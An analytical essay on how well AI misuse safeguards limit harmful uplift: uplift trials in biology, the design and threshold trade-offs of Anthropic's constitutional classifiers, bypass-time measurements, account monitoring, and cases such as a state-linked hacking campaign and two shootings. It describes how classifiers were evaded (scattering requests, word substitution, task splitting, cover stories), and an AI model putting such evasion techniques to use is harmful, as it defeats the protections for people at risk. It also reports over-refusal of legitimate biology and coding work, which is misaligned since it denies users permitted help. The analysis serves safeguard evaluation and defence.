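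The AI model's marking was also unreliable. It marked the notes of 24.7 per cent of participants with chatbots as mentioning a refusal, but also those of 22.1 per cent of participants without chatbots, who had no model to refuse them. It is also unclear what the percentages are percentages of. They match fractions of 77 (69 out of 77 is 89.6 per cent), but the study had only 57 participants, so perhaps someone who worked on several benchmarks was counted more than once.

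Most of these questions are also not requests for help with an attack. An honest biology student could ask why cells in a dish had died, and a well-trained model should answer, so getting that answer does not bypass the model's safeguards.

Some of the tasks triggered refusals. Zhang and colleagues report in an appendix that when they ran four models without human users on the longest task, which concerned the design of a virus, two refused most or all of the prompts. They also report refusals on other benchmarks. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose researchers co-wrote the study, found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the molecular biology test.

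The virus design task was also the only benchmark on which chatbots gave no advantage. Participants with chatbots scored 53.4 per cent and those without scored 58.2. Refusals may explain this result, but the researchers had also given both groups the key scientific paper, which they think removed most of the need for a chatbot. The trial can't separate these explanations.

Some participants had tested language models or written prompts for them before. They may have known how to get around a refusal or phrase a question to avoid one, so they are a poor guide to how ordinary novices would fare. The study's platform logged nearly all queries, so it may still be possible to count the actual refusals and tally what people did next, which would be far more informative than the notes.

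Zhang and colleagues also suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals, because people who see a refusal will look elsewhere. They report no experiment comparing the two. Such answers would also mislead honest people who asked the same questions.

If a developer did want to keep novices from getting this kind of help, limiting access to people who can prove they work in a laboratory would probably work better than a refusal, because few of these participants could have proved it. Most biology students couldn't prove it either, and they would lose a useful tutor.

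### Eight weeks in a laboratory

By early 2025, o3 could outperform 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. It was unclear whether a novice could use such knowledge to do laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run that summer with 153 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

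The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The researchers kept these tasks separate and used harmless materials. They told participants what to achieve but not how, and left them to choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant items.

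The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). This difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

Chatbots may still have helped with parts of the work. In the chatbot group, 68.8 per cent of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and the chatbot group finished this task about six days sooner on average. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the the completion rate was higher in the chatbot group for 21 of them. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. They estimated that chatbots make success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per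 cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a modest reduction in the chance of success and a large increase.

The chatbots were weakest at the DNA task, where they often suggested incorrect sequences and supplies. Participants with chatbots made their first request for materials sooner but asked for the right materials no more often than the other group. Those who used chatbots more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, probably because people learn manual skills more easily by watching someone than by reading.

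The trial was much less informative than its size suggests, because so few people finished. Its designers had expected success rates of 18.8 per cent without chatbots and 40.4 per cent with them. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Novices found growing cells easier than the researchers had expected, and the DNA and virus tasks much harder. A good trial needs a task of medium difficulty, but difficulty is evidently hard to judge in advance.

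### How much a safeguard could have prevented

Hong and colleagues gave participants models with the safety classifiers switched off. They do not mention removing the models' own refusals, but the materials were harmless, so the models probably refused little. A safeguard can only take away help that a model would otherwise give, so the uplift they measured is roughly the most that safeguards could have prevented for people like these in mid-2025.

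On the main outcome, the chatbot group did slightly worse than the internet group, so a safeguard would have had no uplift to prevent. The statistical model gives a higher estimate, with novices 1.32 times as likely to complete the three central tasks if they had chatbots (interval 0.69 to 2.35). In the internet group, 6.6 per cent completed them, so the central estimate implies 8.7 per cent with chatbots and the upper limit implies 15.5 per cent. On these estimates, a perfect safeguard would have prevented about two completions for every hundred novices who tried, and probably no more than nine.

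That ceiling applies to inexperienced people with eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and simplified tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the best models could do, and they expect users to become better at getting help from chatbots. Someone making a real attempt would also have to obtain the materials and set up a laboratory. The trial did not test whether chatbots help with either.

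A given uplift in the laboratory need not raise the risk of an attack by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a finding of fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only a judgement, but it makes sense if many would-be attackers fail for reasons that a chatbot does not change.

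The difference in tasks helps reconcile the two trials' results. A chatbot can do almost all the work of reading a question and choosing an answer, but in a laboratory the person still has to do the work by hand. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* draws a similar contrast between digital analysis and physical work. The trials also used different people, time limits and measures of success, so the gap between 3.4-fold and 1.4-fold can't be attributed to the laboratory alone.

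### Stronger models and expert users

Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. Companies now publish some newer tests with human participants in system cards, the documents released with a model. Most of these tests are small and concern planning, so they are more like the desk trial than the laboratory one.

For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, Anthropic ran trials on writing a virology protocol and on planning a catastrophic scenario. Biologists with doctorates, who started with far more knowledge than the novices, still earned more of the available marks with a model (64 per cent) than with only the internet (37 per cent), although graders judged none of the plans fully workable. By June, Anthropic thought that its next model in the series, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards.

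Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes further tests. The two products are the same model with different safeguards. Participants generally used a version that Anthropic had trained without refusals, because refusals had lowered scores in such tests. Biology experts tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with it and rated its help from 0 to 4. Their median was 2, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Chemistry experts disagreed more. Two compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

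In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in using language models and had 16 hours to design a defence against an invented crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of plant disease specialists, which suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise. But the card describes no group that worked without the model. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without it, but people can easily misjudge what they could have done without help.

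The card also reports mistakes in the model's advice, including doses and yields that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch these errors, while others carried them into their own work. Expertise may therefore increase the uplift a user gets from the model, even though it may also reduce how much help the user needs.

Evidence on novices with newer models is thinner. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Graders checked each plan for 14 elements necessary for it to work. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but acknowledges that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier. Such a trial could easily miss a moderate effect. Comparing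 Beam with Kimi K3 helps show how much releasing Beam would add to the help already available, but it is a poor way to measure how much help either model gives beyond a search engine.

### The missing comparison

Neither of the two large trials can show what refusals achieve, because both compared people who had a model with people who did not, and neither compared models that refused with models that did not. Zhang and colleagues measured uplift with ordinary safeguards in place, on questions that probably triggered few refusals. Hong and colleagues measured it with one of two safeguards switched off, and little for the other to refuse. Subtracting one result from the other would not isolate the effect of refusals, because the tasks were so different.

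Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, makes a broader version of this complaint about biology evaluations, including both trials, and argues that none of them identifies which part of the system between the user and the model changed the answer. Mahato's own study used benchmark questions instead of people. It placed additional filters behind several commercial models and recorded what the filters blocked separately from what the companies' services had already refused. In one experiment, two of the six set-ups passed a test of telling risky requests from harmless ones. Both passed because of refusals by Anthropic's service, and the added filters contributed nothing or made the results slightly worse. In another part of the study, however, Claude Opus 4.8 refused about a third of a set of legitimate biology questions.

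To isolate the effect of refusals, a trial would need three groups doing the same tasks: one using a model with refusals on, one using the same model with refusals off, and one with no model. The full uplift is the gap between the group with refusals off and the group with no model. The residual uplift is the gap between the group with refusals on and the group with no model, provided that participants may reword their requests, keep asking and split up the task. Dividing the residual uplift by the full uplift gives the share that people recover despite the refusals.

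The evidence so far covers only parts of this design.

| Test | Refusals on | Refusals off | No model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | yes | no | yes |
| Hong and colleagues | apparently, but little to refuse | no | yes |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | no | yes | none described |
| SecureBio, GPT-5.6 Sol | yes, without people | yes, without people | no |

The last row comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which compares versions of one model with and without safeguards on getting around the checks that companies run on DNA orders. The version without safeguards set a new high score, and the version with them refused outright. This is good evidence that a refusal can withhold help a capable model would have provided. Measuring how much of that help a determined person would still obtain requires a test in which someone keeps trying after a refusal.

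Nobody has yet filled in a whole row because the tasks must be ones that the model refuses, and researchers can't ask volunteers to work on a real weapon. They could use the method of Nikolić and colleagues to make a model refuse a harmless subject, then measure how many novices get past the refusals and how well they do afterwards.

The trial would also have to be large. If 5 per cent of people succeed without a model and 10 per cent succeed with a model that has its refusals on, a trial would need about 430 people per group, or 1,300 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is more than eight times as many people as Hong and colleagues had. Asking people questions at a desk would be much cheaper, since each person can answer dozens.

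### An estimate of what rewording recovers

Until someone runs such a trial, only a rough calculation is possible. Let *a* be the chance of success without the model and *u* the chance with an unrestricted model. Let *t* be the jailbreak tax, the share of accuracy lost in a bypass, and *q* the chance that the person eventually gets past the refusal. If people who fail go back to the internet, then

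expected success = *q* × (1 − *t*) × *u* + (1 − *q*) × *a*.

The desk trial suggests 5 per cent for *a* and 18 per cent for *u*, if its participants met so few refusals that their models were in effect unrestricted. For *q*, take 64 per cent, the chance that at least one of 20 independent rewordings works when each has a 5 per cent chance. For *t*, take 30 per cent. Then

expected success = 0.64 × 0.7 × 18% + 0.36 × 5% ≈ 9.9%.

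The unrestricted model would have added 13 percentage points. Rewording recovers 4.9 of them, or about 37 per cent, so in this example the refusal removes nearly two-thirds of the uplift even though most people get past it.

Much of that protection comes from the tax. A bypass lowers the person's chance of success from 18 to 12.6 per cent. That drop is 30 per cent of the total chance but 42 per cent of the uplift, because the person would have had a 5 per cent chance without the chatbot. The formula assumes that the person's success falls in proportion to the model's accuracy, but someone who checks the answers against other sources would lose less.

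The result is sensitive to every input, as the table shows. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Assumption changed | Expected success | Uplift recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 37% |
| The person asks only once (*q* = 5%) | 5.4% | 3% |
| Only a quarter of people ever get through (*q* = 25%) | 6.9% | 15% |
| Tax of 8 per cent | 12.4% | 57% |
| No tax | 13.3% | 64% |
| The best alternative gives a 12 per cent chance | 12.4% | 6% |

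Someone who gives up after one refusal gets almost nothing from the model, so refusals would work very well against casual misusers. The 8 per cent tax is close to the average that Zhu and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 4.6, and at that level a persistent person recovers more than half of the uplift. In the last row, the person already has another good source of help, perhaps an open-weight model. An unrestricted chatbot would then add only 6 points, and a bypass recovers less than half a point.

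In the laboratory trial, by contrast, the figure was 6.6 per cent for novices with only the internet, and the model-based estimate was 8.7 per cent for those with chatbots. If bypassing the refusal reduced performance by 30 per cent, the second figure would fall to 6.1 per cent, and a novice who got past the refusal would do slightly worse than one who used only the internet. If it reduced performance by 8 per cent, the figure would be 8.0 per cent, and about two-thirds of the small uplift would remain.

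## Classifiers that block answers the model would give

A classifier can still cut off an answer after someone has persuaded the model to give it. The best-documented classifiers are Anthropic's, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes their first version.

### Written rules and synthetic examples

The developers start with a plain-language list of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. For chemical weapons, the rules permit high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals. The permitted topics matter because a classifier trained mostly on forbidden content would tend to block anything that looked like chemistry.

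A model without refusal training then writes large numbers of questions and answers on both sides of the line. Other programs translate them, paraphrase them and combine them with known types of bypass, and a language model invents further attacks. Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on these examples, along with a pool of ordinary harmless requests. One reads the prompt. The other reads the answer while the model is producing it, and after each token it estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. It stops the answer at the first token where

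P(whole answer is harmful, given the text so far) > threshold.

Because the classifier checks the answer continuously, the chatbot can show the answer as it writes. If the classifier blocks it, the user sees only the beginning. Blocking also depends on the surrounding software, which has to stop the output once the classifier flags it. In one test, a bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after an answer had been flagged, which made one attempt look like a complete bypass.

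### The threshold

Lowering a classifier's threshold blocks more misuse but also more legitimate use. Anthropic's first prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. For the next version, Sharma and colleagues set limits on false alarms, such as an extra 0.5 per cent on a public collection of longer conversations, and chose the thresholds that caught the most bypass attempts within those limits.

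Misuse is so rare that a classifier will usually block more honest conversations than harmful ones. Suppose that ten conversations in a million come from people who want help with a weapon. A classifier that catches all ten and wrongly blocks 0.38 per cent of the others stops 3,800 honest conversations, or 500 if the rate is 0.05 per cent.

Most customers would never notice either rate, because they never ask about anything close to the forbidden subject. False alarms mainly affect people who do, and Sharma and colleagues found the increase more noticeable on chemistry questions. An average over all traffic is therefore a poor measure of what a working chemist experiences.

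### Why a classifier can catch what a refusal misses

Rewording a request changes its apparent intent, but a useful answer still has to contain the same information. If the restaurant checked every reply for the ingredients of the secret sauce, it would still block the shopping list, even though a customer's story about a dinner party might persuade the chatbot to write it. The classifier also has only one task, whereas the model is trained to be both helpful and safe.

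Even when a model agrees to help, a classifier can stop the dangerous part of the answer from reaching the user. People who announce a bypass don't always distinguish between getting the model to agree and obtaining that part of the answer. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have bypassed Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release in June 2026, and that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak.

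Refusals and classifiers both fail when neither the request nor the answer looks dangerous, such as when someone splits a task into harmless parts. They can also fail when the answer is disguised. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers got past Anthropic's first classifiers by scattering a request through innocent text, or by having the model replace revealing words with harmless ones. The classifier that checked answers was not given the prompt, so it could not determine what the harmless words stood for.

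A classifier also can't prevent misuse in subjects its rules leave out. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, for example, do not cover fraud and scams unless they involve malicious software or some other cyber element.

### Attack success with and without the classifiers

Sharma and colleagues tested the improved version on automatically generated bypass attempts aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. They kept only prompts that worked on a model without refusal training, and for the test used 5,681 whose techniques were absent from the classifiers' training examples. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected only by its refusals, 86 per cent of these prompts succeeded. With the classifiers, 4.4 per cent did, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

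The classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. They also raised the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points, which is only about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled.

To compare the safeguards, the researchers also ran a sample of prompts that people had written to attack the prototype against several set-ups. The attacks succeeded about 16 per cent of the time with no safeguards, 14 per cent with refusals, 2 per cent with refusals and a classifier on the prompt, and 0.5 per cent when a second classifier also checked the answer. Refusals therefore accounted for only about two percentage points of the reduction. These attackers had carefully worded their prompts to sound innocent, often to the point of changing the question. Refusals would have accounted for much more of the reduction in a sample of plain requests from casual misusers.

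The 4.4 per cent is also a rate per attempt, so someone who kept trying would have a higher overall chance of success, although no single technique in the test got answers to all ten questions.

### Universal bypasses and the public challenge

Anthropic concentrates on universal bypasses, which work on the great majority of questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice needs detailed, reliable answers to many questions and cannot check them, so a trick that gets one answer is of little use. This argument is persuasive for a beginner attempting a long project, but weaker for an expert who lacks one piece of information.

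Anthropic first looked for universal bypasses by offering up to $15,000 to people who could get ten forbidden answers out of the prototype. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a 90 per cent interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody obtained all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. In many of the more successful reports, participants had reworded the question until it was nearly harmless, or had obtained very long answers that scored points with the automated grader. But the prototype refused 44 per cent of its traffic, too much for a product a company could sell, so the result showed only that strong protection was possible with a high refusal rate.

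A public challenge followed in February 2025. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people sent more than 300,000 messages in a week, trying to pass eight levels that each required an answer about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. The Decoder reports that participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, or 11 hours per person, and that someone had passed all eight levels within six days. Four teams shared $55,000. HackerOne lists one team with a universal bypass, one with a borderline universal bypass, and two that used several separate bypasses.

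Nearly everyone failed, which is good evidence that the classifiers would stop most people who try for a day or two. The few who succeeded matter more if they tell others how they did it. A single attacker would need fewer than 3,700 hours, because that total includes the time spent by everyone who failed.

### A cheaper successor

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate checks on prompt and answer with one classifier that reads both together, so that it can recognise a code agreed earlier in the conversation. This increased the compute required by half. They then added a less compute-intensive classifier that screens every exchange first and passes on only the suspicious ones.

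In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula that takes a weighted sum of numbers the model computes anyway while it writes. It costs almost nothing to run. The researchers averaged its readings over 16 tokens during training so that one odd word would not block a harmless answer. About 5.5 per cent of traffic goes on to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two:

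final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Combining the two kinds of classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Two ordinary classifiers agreed with each other more, and pairing them improved protection less.

The table compares the four designs. A serious bypass is one that gets the model to answer at least six of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

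| Design | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Answer read together with prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computing is large and hard to dispute. Anthropic says the final version adds about 1 per cent. It also says that refusals fell by 87 per cent, but this compares the final version's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent of the 2025 study. In the side-by-side comparison, with the older design recalibrated, refusals fell by about a third, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

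The gain in protection is less certain, because luck could explain some of it. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious bypasses on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of one or none.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a bypass that got answers to all eight questions. They had found none for the third design either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal bypasses against the best-defended systems. The automated attack that Zhu and colleagues reported also got past newer classifiers. These results suggest that a bounty programme is weak evidence of what a well-equipped team can do.

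### Measuring protection in hours

The UK's AI Security Institute measures protection by how long its experts need to find a bypass. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by institute member Davies (2025), gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours. The experts were looking for a universal bypass, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They have found a way past every system they tested.

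The strongest protection covers only some subjects. Davies reports that bypassing safeguards took five hours for requests about biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The latest models from some companies took about 30 minutes to bypass, and those from others took about five hours. More capable models were not reliably harder to bypass, and capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in difficulty. Davies attributes the differences to companies' deliberate investment in protecting particular subjects, so safeguards will not necessarily improve as models do.

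The times in Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 paper are longer. Successful testers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find a universal bypass of the oldest design, and 100 hours for the only one found against the second. The only serious bypass of the final version took 30 hours. These figures aren't comparable with the institute's, because the testers, the questions and the definition of success all differed. There are also few of them, and a different expert might, by luck, have found a bypass in an afternoon.

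Even so, the time an expert needs to get past a model's safeguards is more informative than the model's refusal rate on a fixed list of prompts. An expert changes approach after every failure, so the time taken reflects rewording, persistence and splitting the request into parts. Two models could each refuse 99 per cent of the same list, yet an expert might need 10 minutes to get past one and seven hours to get past the other.

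Seven hours of work would discourage nearly all casual misusers, but it is a small part of a project that takes months. Even so, every failed attempt gives the company another chance to notice the account.

The cost per person falls quickly once someone shares a bypass. If finding it takes *H* hours and copying it takes *c* hours, then for *n* users the average is

hours per user = *H*/*n* + *c*.

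If a bypass takes 100 hours to find and six minutes to copy, a thousand users spend an average of 12 minutes each. But if attackers post it publicly, the company can also read the post and retrain its classifier. A private bypass may last longer but helps fewer people.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity bypasses scores each one on four measures. A technique that is already public gets the maximum score for discoverability, while one that needs months of specialist work or that a trusted person keeps secret can score zero. The other three scores cover how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how much effort it takes to use. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating regardless of its other scores. Attack success rates don't account for what existing tools already provide, so this scale comes much closer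 to measuring residual uplift.

### The safeguards on current Claude models

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, alongside a less restricted version for selected organisations. When a classifier is triggered, a weaker Claude model answers instead. This still gives honest users some help, while limiting people with bad intentions to what the weaker model can offer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

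*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious person. In August, the company rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology queries sent to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. Fable 5 still would not handle virology, toxicology or molecular design, which left it unusable for professional research. The announcement says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but does not give figures for how many it missed before and after the change.

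Within days, Amazon researchers bypassed the cybersecurity classifier and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls on 12 June. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it withdrew the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration code. If so, the bypass gave users nothing they couldn't have got from another chatbot. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, though it did name the models it compared.

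The company retrained the classifier, which now blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The retrained classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Similarly, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused more harmless questions after researchers trained it to refuse harmful requests reworded in the past tense.

Later versions have recovered some of this lost usefulness. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider margin of caution on cybersecurity, but says it produces fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as strong as the previous model's.

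### The pause on new releases

Three weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

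The admission is more credible than Anthropic's praise for its own safeguards, because delaying a product costs money. It also suits Amodei's argument, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the industry should slow down. It doesn't necessarily mean the classifiers on Fable 5.2 are failing, since Anthropic kept selling that model.

A stronger model needs better classifiers even if attackers get no better at bypassing them. Suppose an unguarded model raises a novice's chance of success by 20 percentage points, and one attacker in ten gets past the classifiers. The average increase across all attackers is then 2 points. If the next model would raise a novice's chance by 40 points, Anthropic has to cut the share of attackers who get past from one in ten to one in twenty to keep the average at 2 points.

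## Monitoring accounts and banning users

Monitoring covers an account's history, and sometimes several accounts that seem to belong to one person. It can therefore reveal links between questions asked a week apart, which a classifier that checks one exchange at a time would miss. It can also lead to a ban and, unlike a refusal, a report to the police.

### From an automated flag to the police

After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy explained the company's procedure in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, an automated system picks out accounts for human reviewers to examine. The reviewers decide whether the user broke OpenAI's rules, which can lead to a ban, and whether to refer the user to the police. A referral required evidence of "credible and imminent planning", which is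 much stronger evidence than a ban required. Another system checks whether banned users open new accounts.

Account reviewers can see evidence that isn't available to a model answering a single message. In the restaurant example, twenty refusals in separate conversations would each look routine, but someone reading the whole account would see one customer who kept asking, each day about a different part of the recipe. If the restaurant closed the account and a new customer with the same payment card asked about mustard, the restaurant could guess that it was the same person.

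### Attackers with a cover story

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its programming agent. It traced the activity to a hacking campaign that it named GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to get into about 30 organisations (Fortune, 2025). The targets included government agencies, technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers, and the group breached a small number of them (Qasim, 2025, *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*).

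According to Anthropic, the operators told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. They also broke the attack into small technical tasks. Real security testers routinely ask for the same tasks, so Claude had little reason to refuse any one of them.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three leading models refused a request with an openly malicious introduction but complied with a request for identical actions with a different introduction. The researchers, most of them at the security company Irregular, want models to judge the technical content of a request and ignore its stated purpose. They acknowledge that this would not be enough against a campaign like GTG-1002, where each request contributes little, and that developers also need controls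 that work across requests.

Monitoring eventually connected the requests, but the group broke into some of its targets before Anthropic banned it. A state agency could probably have run a similar campaign without Claude, using more people or more time. Attackers with fewer people may gain more from it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its threat report for September, says that the same way of working has since spread to lone individuals, who have run campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

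The September report also describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group ran several copies of Claude at once and gave each a role, such as writing code or reviewing it. They hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all.

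The group test-fired a guided rocket and within hours was asking Claude what had gone wrong, which suggests the test failed. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had fielded a working weapon. It discovered the group through an internal investigation into suspected weapons development, banned the accounts and shared information with public and private partners. The ban could cut off further help from Claude, but the group had already built simulation tools that ran offline without it.

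It is unclear how much Claude improved the group's chances. They already had the hardware and knew how to work with it, so Claude mainly saved them from finding programmers. A classifier for weapons engineering might have stopped more of the work, and Anthropic has recently introduced new classifiers for weapons and high-yield explosives. Monitoring can therefore be useful after a ban if a company uses what it learned to improve the controls that act sooner.

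OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a refusal that seems to have achieved little. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert online campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user also had it edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations". Those reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. They also described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on local machines.

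OpenAI banned the account. An organisation of that size could easily plan a campaign by itself or with another model, so neither the refusal nor the ban is likely to have delayed it for long. OpenAI learned about the operation because ChatGPT had helped with the office work, and investigators would have had much less to read if ChatGPT had refused that too.

### The shootings in Canada and Florida

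In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had repeatedly described scenes of gun violence. OpenAI banned the account. Staff considered telling the police but decided against it, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge and then herself. OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account.

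In her letter, O'Leary says that OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may not mention the target, means or timing. Under the new criteria, the company would have reported the account it banned in June. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack, since the police might have found no grounds to act, but they would have had more than seven months to investigate.

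Teachers, students and a principal from the school sued OpenAI in September, alleging that it made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits over the attack, arguing that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn when a patient threatens an identifiable person (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). This argument is compatible with O'Leary's letter, which describes a voluntary policy.

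OpenAI's court filing also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had advised her on avoiding OpenAI's moderation and on making a gun with a 3D printer. Both accounts could be true, because someone refused that often also had many chances to get an answer, and the number of refusals doesn't show how often she got one.

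Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of killing two people and injuring six at Florida State University in April 2025, had also used ChatGPT. After an initial review of his chats, state prosecutors believe ChatGPT advised him on when he would encounter more people on campus, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). There are no reports that OpenAI had banned him. The company said it identified the account after learning of the attack and then gave the information to the police, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

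OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available from public sources. If so, refusing those questions would have done little to hinder him. Monitoring might have done more, because a question about when a campus is busy can look very different alongside the person's other questions. But OpenAI argues in a civil case that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

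### Cases that companies did not find

Companies' threat reports cover only misuse they know of, and companies choose which cases to include. Anthropic says its September report covers the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. Anthropic also examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. These were only some of its bans, chosen because it had enough detail to study them.

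No number of such cases gives a detection rate, which is

detection rate = caught / (caught + missed).

A company that caught 100 dangerous users would have a detection rate of about 90 per cent if it missed 11 others, and 10 per cent if it missed 900. Its threat report could be the same in both cases.

The two shooting cases became known because of the attacks, so they aren't subject to this bias. OpenAI had flagged one of the two accounts beforehand. Two cases are far too few to estimate a rate, and they leave out everyone who asked a chatbot for help and then did nothing, or whom the police stopped first.

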